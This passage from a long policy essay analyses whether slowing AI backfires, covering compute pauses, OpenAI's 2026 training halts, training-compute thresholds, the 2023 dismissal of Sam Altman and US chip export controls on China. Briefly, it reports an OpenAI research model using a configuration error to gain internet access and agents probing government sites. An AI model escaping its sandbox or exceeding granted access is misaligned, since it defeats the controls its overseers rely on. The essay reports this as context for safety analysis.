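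Belrose's estimate for chips also suggests that much of the overhang depends on what companies choose to buy. Doubling every two and a half years is about 32% a year. If compute for the largest runs grows fourfold a year, better chips account for a factor of about 1.3, and using more chips for longer accounts for the remaining factor of three. Chips will probably keep improving during a short freeze, because other customers want them too. Whether AI companies keep increasing their purchases at the same pace depends on how soon they expect to use the chips.

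### What could cause an overshoot, or make the delay last

The most familiar fear is that a government outside the pause might see an opportunity and fund an AI programme it would not otherwise have funded. That programme would accelerate AI only if it reached the frontier and then went beyond where the paused companies would otherwise have been. Reaching the frontier alone would take a country several months behind much of a one-year freeze. The extra spending could easily bring that country closer to the lead without making any capability arrive earlier than it would have without the pause.

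Companies subject to the pause could overshoot by improving their methods. If the law limits only the size of a training run, they will have spare chips and researchers, and can use both for thousands of smaller experiments. When the freeze ends, they will have as much compute as before and better methods than they would have found without it. AI systems could do some of this research, since a freeze on new training runs would not stop companies from using the models they already have.

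The end of the pause could also be more competitive than the beginning. Companies that were behind would have caught up, as critics of the 2023 letter feared, and every company would know when the others could resume. They could reserve chips and electricity for that day and cut safety testing short to avoid losing the first few weeks. Lifting the pause in steps, or only when developers meet a safety standard, would make such a race harder.

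Lower investment could also make the delay last. Developers pay for the next model partly with revenue from the last one and partly with money from investors who expect better products. If a pause reduces both, developers will order fewer chips, and chipmakers will postpone new factories. A factory takes years to build, so a year of weak orders could limit supply long after the pause ends. Investors might also demand higher returns to cover the risk that governments stop the industry again.

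Engineers also learn to train larger models partly from problems they meet with the current one, so a team that skips a generation may waste months on failed runs. Safety measures adopted during a pause can also keep using resources after it ends. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the AI activity it monitored, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. If a company monitored everything this way with a fixed number of chips, it would have about 17% less compute left for other work. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is a one-time delay of about a month and a half.

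For compute alone, a pause seems more likely to cause lasting delay than an overshoot. Chip factories were already expanding about as fast as they could, and a ban on the largest runs seems unlikely to make anyone order more chips than before. An overshoot would more plausibly come from better methods, because a company can redirect its researchers in a week.

### OpenAI's partial pause

The events of 2026 offer a small test of what rivals do when a leading company stops. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: the July attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross the company's own threshold for critical hacking ability.

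OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it secured its research systems and tried to break into them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its "largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold" while it studied smaller runs. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

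The pause did not delay the next product. Altman had said it would affect only later releases, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than three weeks after the announcement. Within days, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting that month, Altman also discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies.

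OpenAI then paused again, halting training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause that Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts at 11 days.

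The two stoppages add up to 25 days, and they covered different work. OpenAI's later models may have been delayed by about that much, or by more if the largest run stayed on hold for long. The frontier was probably delayed by less, since Anthropic was at least as far ahead and kept training. There is no sign that Anthropic hurried because OpenAI had stopped. It must have started work on its August model before the announcement, and probably on its September model too. OpenAI's restraint may have made it easier for Anthropic to delay its next training run in November, in which case rebound was negative. But Anthropic had its own safety problems and might have delayed anyway.

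Two pauses of about two weeks are weak evidence of what a year-long pause would do. A rival can't raise money, buy chips and train a new model in two weeks, and OpenAI had made clear that it would soon resume. 刘 reports suspicions that the motive was marketing, or that companies would start to blame safety when a training run was going badly. An outsider can't easily tell such a pause from one made for safety. Computing power was also short. According to Siddiqui, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because Astra was so heavily used. If a run was failing or had no chips to spare, stopping it caused little delay.

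The episode does count against the idea that safety work stalls during a pause. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). But this was security work, which is easier to do with existing models than research on aligning much more capable ones.

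### When better methods matter more than compute

The worked example assumed that freezing compute would freeze capabilities. Kaplan undermined this assumption in a statement published on 4 December 2026, which said that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of designing and training models, had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates had generally been too high.

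Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and that better methods make each unit of compute eight times as productive each year. (The second figure is invented.) A model's effective compute then grows 32-fold a year. If governments freeze compute for a year and the methods keep improving at the same rate, effective compute still grows eightfold. Without the freeze, developers would have reached that level in about seven months, so the year-long freeze delays them by only about five months.

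The overhang shrinks for the same reason. Developers can use better methods in runs of the permitted size as soon as they find them, so only the fourfold growth in chips is left to exploit when the freeze ends. Limits like Pachocki's would also leave better methods unused until the end, so they would hold back more progress than limits on compute but leave more catching up to do afterward.

Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If governments cap only the size of individual training runs, companies can move the spare chips to experiments and speed up the kind of progress that has mattered most. A cap on each company's total research compute should slow improvements in methods as well, but it is harder to check, and companies would resist it more. To enforce it, an inspector would need to know how a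 developer divides its compute between uses, which is one of the measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Existing laws and proposals often apply only to models above a training compute threshold, commonly 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a 10^26 threshold could miss some powerful models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, and that McCandlish expects the change to affect his company more than most others. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

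Lowering the threshold makes it harder to enforce. A developer needs roughly 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, assuming each runs at 40% of its maximum speed, but only about 2,900 to perform 10^25. Far more organisations own 2,900 chips than 29,000, and a smaller data centre is easier to hide. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. If a frontier model takes so little compute, a country or company outside the agreement could soon train a dangerous one on unmonitored machines.

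Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its models, and that the strongest ones may well have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, a compute limit would still slow development of the strongest models. It would have less effect on the models just below them, and each improvement in methods would bring more of today's frontier within reach of people who are not subject to the limit.

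## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman

Unlike the organisers of the 2023 pause letter, who had no power over the companies they addressed, OpenAI's board had power over OpenAI. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, most of its members held no shares, and its stated duty was to humanity. On 17 November 2023, eight months after the letter, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Many people concluded that a safety faction had tried to slow AI down and had left OpenAI freer to race than before. When the people involved testified about their reasons in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026, they talked mostly about honesty rather than the speed of AI development.

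### Five days in November

The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. All four voted to dismiss Altman. In its Friday announcement, OpenAI (2023) said he was dismissed because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company within hours.

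The directors had not consulted Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he could not get a clear explanation from them and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. The directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*), but Amodei declined.

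Early on Monday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff then threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board resigned, and said that Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed the letter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They included Sutskever, who later testified that he had feared the turmoil would destroy the company.

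On Tuesday night the two sides made a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by the software executive Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft got a seat as a non-voting observer. Altman told the staff that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers.

Some of the 97% of staff who signed a letter supporting Altman had reasons to sign other than confidence in him. Employees were about to sell some of their shares, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley testified about how that sale coincided with the dismissal. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for superhuman AI, signed because she was worried about safety. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she told the jury that she expected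 OpenAI's employees to end up at Microsoft if Altman did not return, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety.

Campbell had good reason to expect this. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the supercomputers it ran on. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. The board could dismiss an executive, but it could not stop the same people from doing the same work elsewhere. If the directors had held out, the move might have delayed development by a few months, but the work would probably have continued under a company with no nonprofit above it.

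### Was it an attempt to slow AI?

The company denied from the start that safety was the issue. A message to employees that weekend, quoted in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023), blamed a "breakdown in communications" and ruled out any connection with OpenAI's safety practices. Shear wrote that he had asked the directors for their reasons and that they had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety". According to OpenAI's summary, the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024, after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, that the decision came from a loss of trust and not from concern about product safety or "the pace of development". It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

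These denials came from a company in crisis, an interim chief executive trying to hold it together, and a law firm working for the board that had replaced the dissenters. Some early press reports suggested otherwise. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, written the Monday after the dismissal, cited reporting that the directors were uncomfortable with how aggressively Altman was commercialising GPT-4.

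At the trial, though, the directors gave much the same reason as they had in 2023. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Fortune (2024) had earlier reported her claim that Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. That dispute began with a paper she co-wrote that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, which made it hard to oversee the business.

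Murati's testimony is harder for either side to use. She said that Altman was "creating chaos" and sometimes deceived her, but also that she wanted him to stay and had pressed the board for a better justification. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. The jury did not have to decide whom to believe, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

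Safety was a factor in the dismissal, mainly as one of the subjects on which the directors thought Altman had misled them. McCauley said he had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the internal safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo. Microsoft had also tested a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had approved it. Campbell did not think the model in India was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to get used to following its own rules before the technology became more powerful. In his memo to the directors, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and also of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

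The directors therefore seem to have wanted a chief executive who would tell them what they needed to know. They might later have used that information to delay something, but there is no sign that they planned to do so that November. They gave the job first to Murati, who already ran research and products, and then to Shear, who said he wanted to keep commercialising the company's models. Nobody ordered a halt to training. The proposed merger with Anthropic would probably have slowed frontier AI development more than anything else they considered, because it would have removed a competitor. However, they discussed it only after the dismissal had begun to go wrong.

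So the dismissal was only in a broad sense an attempt to make AI safer, and hardly an attempt to slow its development. Any acceleration it caused would therefore count as backfire, as with RLHF.

### The new board and the safety teams

The dismissal directly caused the change of board. In March 2024 Altman regained his board seat, and the company added three directors with backgrounds in philanthropy, law and consumer technology. It also set up a whistleblower hotline and tightened its rules on conflicts of interest. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). By May 2026 the nonprofit's board had eight members. One of them, Zico Kolter, chaired a safety committee and did not sit on the board of the for-profit business.

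The connection with the safety teams is less direct. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team shortly afterwards. The team had studied how to control AI much more capable than people. Leike, who had helped develop RLHF, complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on AGI safety had left by August. That autumn OpenAI also closed Campbell's team, AGI Readiness, and about half its members left the company.

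Sutskever's departure almost certainly followed from the dismissal, and a team that loses its leaders is easier to close. But OpenAI's shift towards products had begun before the dismissal. After ChatGPT's success, the company took computing power away from research groups to keep up with user demand, and safety-minded employees resented it, according to Understanding AI's summary of reporting in The Atlantic. Campbell described a gradual change from a research organisation to a product company. Anthropic's founders had already left in 2020. The dismissal probably sped up the 2024 departures by exposing who was on which side, but the teams might have shrunk anyway.

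Closing a safety team also has no obvious effect on the pace of development. It frees some computing power for other work, but it drives away skilled people, some of whom take their knowledge to competitors. Todor Markov, one of twelve former employees who filed a court brief against OpenAI's restructuring, was working at Anthropic when Fortune (2025) reported on the brief.

### The restructuring and the new laboratories

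In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The change removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and gave Microsoft rights to technology developed after AGI, which the original contracts had excluded. Nadella conceded that Microsoft now held a larger stake in the business than the nonprofit did.

The pressure to restructure went back years. OpenAI's founders discussed for-profit structures in 2017 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Altman testified that there was no other way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The best argument for linking the restructuring to the dismissal is that the old directors might have blocked the change or demanded better terms for the nonprofit. But they were on the board when OpenAI accepted $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023.

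Two people at the centre of the crisis later started their own laboratories. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, and investors gave it $1 billion within three months. This probably would not have happened so soon if he had not voted to dismiss Altman. Murati stayed until September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines Lab the following February. The link between the dismissal and her laboratory is weaker, because her complaints about Altman began before the dismissal and, according to her testimony as reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), continued after he returned.

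New laboratories can make a race worse, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but they can also slow the leader by hiring its best people. Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so it put little pressure on other companies to rush out products. Neither of the new laboratories had led the field by late 2026, and any acceleration they caused was probably small.

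### Releases and money before and after

If the dismissal removed an obstacle, OpenAI might have released models faster or raised money more easily afterward. The table lists its main releases and investments before and after November 2023.

| Year | Main releases | Large investments |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 (February) | $1 billion from Microsoft |
| 2020 | GPT-3 (May) | None |
| 2021 | None of this size | About $2 billion from Microsoft |
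| 2022 | GPT-3.5 (early in the year), ChatGPT (November) | None |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March), GPT-4 Turbo (November, before the dismissal) | $10 billion from Microsoft (January) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1-preview (September) | $6.6 billion from a group of investors (October) |
| 2025 | o3 (April), GPT-5 (August) | Up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank (March) |

OpenAI was busier after the dismissal, but it had been speeding up since ChatGPT. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, which is not much shorter than the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The reasoning models o1 and o3 were a bigger step, and their timing fits the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. But OpenAI had started on them before the dismissal. Reporters at the time described an internal project called Q*, which was meant to improve mathematical reasoning and seems to have led to o1.

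The dismissal is known to have changed the date of only one launch. OpenAI postponed the opening of its store for customised chatbots from November 2023 to January 2024.

In late 2023 investors valued OpenAI at about $86 billion in an employee share sale, which they agreed before the dismissal and completed after it. By May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion. This tenfold rise works out at about 2.5-fold a year, no faster than in the year before the dismissal, when the valuation roughly tripled. OpenAI's competitors were also raising far more money than in 2023, although their boards had not dismissed anyone.

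### Did OpenAI lose a brake?

Altman used to cite the board as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he said in June 2023. On a pessimistic reading, OpenAI lost its last internal brake in the events that followed his dismissal. Understanding AI predicted on the Monday after the dismissal that Altman would emerge more powerful wherever he ended up, and that nobody would be able to stop him. An associate professor of management told MacLellan that the directors might have been right to act but had put OpenAI's mission at risk by giving up control.

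The philosopher Toby Ord doubted that the board had ever had much power to slow OpenAI. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," he says in the Wired article *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. But if the board had been powerless all along, he thought it was probably good that everyone now knew. A safeguard that doesn't work can do harm by persuading governments that they needn't provide one. One of the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act drew this lesson within days, and McCauley later testified that the failure was a reason for stronger regulation.

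The trial gave Ord's view some support. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and said she wasn't surprised, because the board was used to being poorly informed. Directors can't delay a launch they don't know about, and nobody at the trial described a case in which the old board had held back a model.

Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the premise that safety was the motive. In *OpenAI #12*, drawing on an investigation by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, he argues that Altman's dishonesty justified the dismissal and that Altman's allies spread a false story about safety activists trying to destroy the company. He thinks the directors handled the dismissal badly. They relied on Murati for much of their evidence but, partly to protect her as a source, did not tell even her why they had acted, and she then turned against them. WilmerHale also criticised the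 board for acting in haste, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

If Mowshowitz is right, the intervention could have worked. The directors might have replaced Altman without a revolt if they had explained themselves and secured Murati's support, and perhaps Microsoft's. This is plausible, since several senior people shared the directors' complaints. It would still have been difficult, because Microsoft had the licence and money to take in the staff whatever the directors said.

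Mowshowitz's account of the board's membership weakens the pessimistic reading. The board once had nine members, and Mowshowitz counts five of them as loyal to Altman. Three of those five left and were not replaced, which gave the other four directors a majority. Altman could have filled the empty seats at any time, and by Toner's account he was already trying to remove her. The independent majority that the directors risked by dismissing him might therefore have quietly disappeared within a year or so anyway.

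### Why lost oversight is not the same as faster AI

Mowshowitz believes that Altman used his victory to purge OpenAI of most of its strongest alignment researchers, and that the company stopped talking about the worst dangers of AI. Even if he is right, these changes did not necessarily make any capability arrive sooner. Losing oversight changes the pace of development only if someone would have used that oversight to stop something.

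Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old board would have had a one-in-five chance of making OpenAI hold back an important model for six months. Losing the board then removes 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months of expected delay at OpenAI. If a competitor is one month behind, it removes only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 months, or about six days, of expected delay at the frontier. Losing a one-in-five chance of stopping the model would still be very serious if that model would have caused a disaster at OpenAI.

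AI development can also speed up under an attentive board if the directors think the benefits are worth it, and a company with weak oversight can slow down if its managers want to. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 without its old directors, while Altman publicly favoured slowing down. Nobody has yet seen the new board insist on a pause he opposed.

The dismissal probably weakened oversight at OpenAI, though by less than it seems if the independent majority was already fragile. The evidence that it sped up AI is much weaker. It could most plausibly have done so through the restructuring, if the old directors would have refused it and OpenAI could not then have paid for as much computing power. Even in that case, some of the money OpenAI failed to raise would have gone to Anthropic, xAI or Google, so the frontier would have slowed less than OpenAI.

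## US chip export controls and China's chip and AI industries

The US government has been trying to slow China's AI industry by limiting its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, and Huawei, its main Chinese rival, both argue that these export controls have backfired by speeding up China's own chip industry. They have a good case for some kinds of chips and chipmaking machines. But even if China's chip industry grows faster, Chinese AI companies can still end up with less computing power than they would have bought from Nvidia.

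### What the controls restrict, and why

The modern controls began in April 2018, when the United States briefly cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American chips. It restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019. That July, under American pressure, the Dutch government cancelled a licence to sell an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer. EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. In December 2020 the US government also stopped SMIC from buying American equipment used specifically for the most advanced chips, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

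In October 2022 the US expanded its controls from particular Chinese companies to all of China. The new rules covered powerful AI chips, the machines for making them, and help from American engineers. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with connections to other chips slowed enough to stay just within the limits. The US extended the rules to cover the H800 a year later, and Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own rules on chipmaking machines. In December 2024 the US added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data.

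The government's reasons were mainly military and strategic. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a geopolitical effort to deny Chinese companies the compute for frontier models with military and civilian uses. A think-tank paper, CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, says the aim in 2022 was to prevent a Chinese chip industry that could compete at the most advanced level. Some people who worry about AI safety also support the controls, because a longer American lead might leave room for a slowdown. But the controls were meant to slow China, so it is fair to judge them first by what happened there.

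Since 2025 the policy has gone back and forth. Late that year, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's latest, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications case by case, and it later approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them.

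The Chinese government then held back most of the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it allowed some imports case by case but required companies to keep most of their US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. By early November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

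On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended in October. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

Two days later a new American rule took effect, aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, explained that customers were using remote access to foreign data centres to get around the limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil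 and Thailand. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule had changed little by early December.

### How denial can build an industry

For decades the Chinese government urged companies to buy Chinese chips, but most preferred foreign ones, which were better. Export controls changed their incentives, because a company that might lose its foreign supplier next year has a good reason to start buying from a local one now, even if the local product is worse. The local supplier can then hire engineers and build factories with some confidence that orders will come.

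This matters most for companies that make chipmaking machines. A new etching machine rarely works well at first. Its maker has to run it on thousands of wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, find out why some failed, and adjust the machine. Only a working factory can supply those wafers, and a manager who can buy a reliable American machine would be foolish to risk the factory's output on an untested Chinese one. If the American machine is no longer for sale, or may not be next year, the manager has to let Chinese engineers test and adjust theirs in the factory.

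The threat also helped bring in money and people. After the ZTE episode, China's central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. A team that included former ASML engineers has reportedly built an EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from old ASML machines. A laboratory machine needs much more work before it can run day and night in a factory, but few companies would have paid for such a project while they could buy ASML's machines.

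Export controls also deprive China's chip industry of foreign help. Until October 2022, foreign toolmakers trained their Chinese customers, helped plan factories, repaired machines, and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes. Chinese toolmakers could buy American components and hire American consultants. Controls can therefore increase the effort China puts into domestic supply while making that effort less productive, and which effect is larger is an empirical question.

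### What China's chip industry can make

Chinese suppliers have taken over much of their home market. Bernstein, a research firm, estimated that Chinese companies made 17% of the country's AI chips in 2023 and projected 55% by 2027, according to Forkast. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that another firm, TrendForce, expects foreign suppliers' share of the AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. TrendForce expects the share held by specialist suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon to grow from 46% to 56%, with most of the rest going to chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves. The two firms count different things, but both project a rapid shift. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Huawei's AI chip sales were $7.5 billion in 2025.

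A larger share does not mean more computing power, because the total may have shrunk. In 2024 Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend AI chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. If Nvidia had stopped selling to China, Huawei's share would have risen sharply even if it had made no more chips.

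Huawei's output of AI chips is tiny compared with Nvidia's worldwide output. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, very generously, that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's total computing power would be about 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's in those years, a falling share because Nvidia is growing faster. The article argues for keeping the controls, but its 2026 figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of below 4%.

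SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend processors, seems to have enough factory capacity to make millions of Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside the processors). 20,000 advanced wafers a month would be enough, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 45,000 a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*, which reports this estimate, adds that a smaller proportion of SMIC's chips work.

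Memory is the tighter limit. Without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), an AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that Chinese memory makers had a record year in 2026, but that none was producing HBM in volume by late November and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relied only on Chinese memory. The rest of Huawei's output depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM and on slower substitutes. As Chinese memory production grows, Epoch expects the main constraint to become the weaker performance of Huawei's processors, which it expects to lag Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

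The best evidence that the controls backfired comes from chipmaking machines. Before the controls tightened, Chinese toolmakers supplied about 10–15% of their home market. The CSIS paper on localisation reports that their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, beating the government's target of 30%. It reached 40% for etching and thin-film deposition machines. But most of these machines probably went to factories that make older kinds of chips. Naura, one of the largest Chinese toolmakers, reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes). SMIC still struggles to get beyond 7 nanometres, while TSMC makes chips for Nvidia on much more advanced processes.

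The US export controls may well have sped up China's progress toward being able to equip an ordinary chip factory, while delaying its ability to make a chip as good as Nvidia's best.

### What China would have done anyway

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2018. A 2006 national plan called for self-sufficiency, and in 2015 the government published targets for each kind of chipmaking machine, including Chinese-made EUV lithography before 2030. In 2021, before the October 2022 controls, Naura received $1.3 billion in state support, according to the CSIS study of toolmakers.

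This last example is weaker than it looks, because the money may have been a response to measures the United States had already taken against ZTE, Huawei and SMIC by 2021. A 2015 state investment in AMEC, another toolmaker, is better evidence because no recent American control could have prompted it.

The 2015 programme aimed for Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they supplied about 30%, despite an estimated $150 billion in public funding. Chinese toolmakers did beat their target in 2025, after the controls had driven customers towards them. This suggests that the controls made a difference, since China had long wanted to replace foreign suppliers but customers were slow to switch.

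However, China has made its fastest progress in industries where the United States did not restrict exports. Chinese companies dominate both solar cells and the machines that make them. In electric cars, Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and helped build up more than 60 local suppliers, which now also sell to its Chinese competitors. The CSIS study does not claim that controls would have stopped either industry. But if selling freely to China can also build up Chinese competitors, China might have become less dependent on American chips even without export controls.

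The timing of the controls may have sped up China's efforts to replace American technology. The measures of 2018 to 2020 frightened Chinese leaders and companies, giving them a new reason to replace it, while most Chinese toolmakers could still buy American parts and advice that helped them do so. The rules of October 2022 removed much of that help. CSIS offers this as one plausible reading of its data, and it fits the general risk that weak measures can provoke a reaction without causing much delay.

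### Comparing companies

A better test would compare Chinese companies that faced restrictions with similar ones that did not, before and after the restrictions took effect. If the restricted companies increased their research spending or their purchases of Chinese equipment more than the others did, the restrictions would be a likely cause.

Comparing restricted companies with unrestricted ones is hard in practice. Washington restricts the companies it considers most advanced or most dangerous, and these might have grown faster than the others anyway. Unrestricted companies also react to the controls, because they expect to be restricted next. Yangtze Memory (YMTC), a memory-chip maker, began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it. More than 800 people from the company and its suppliers worked on this full time, and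 it formed new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. A simple comparison would count YMTC as unrestricted in 2019, and would therefore understate how much the controls spurred Chinese companies to replace American technology.

In a 2024 study, Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three other economists used records of who supplies whom to examine how American suppliers responded to export controls. Once a supplier's Chinese customers came under the controls, the supplier became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover. Companies that never appeared on an American list therefore lost suppliers too and had to look for replacements.

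A simpler analysis by CSIS tracked the research spending of the eight largest Chinese toolmakers that publish accounts. Spending grew extremely fast from 2015 onwards, before and after the controls, but its growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. If the 2022 rules had caused the boom, growth should have sped up. However, Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines in case of further restrictions, which may have temporarily reduced orders for Chinese ones. The accounts also exclude Huawei's own toolmaking subsidiaries, which could account for a large part of the reaction. The data end in 2024, so they exclude the year in which the toolmakers' market share rose by ten percentage points.

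### What Nvidia and Huawei stand to gain

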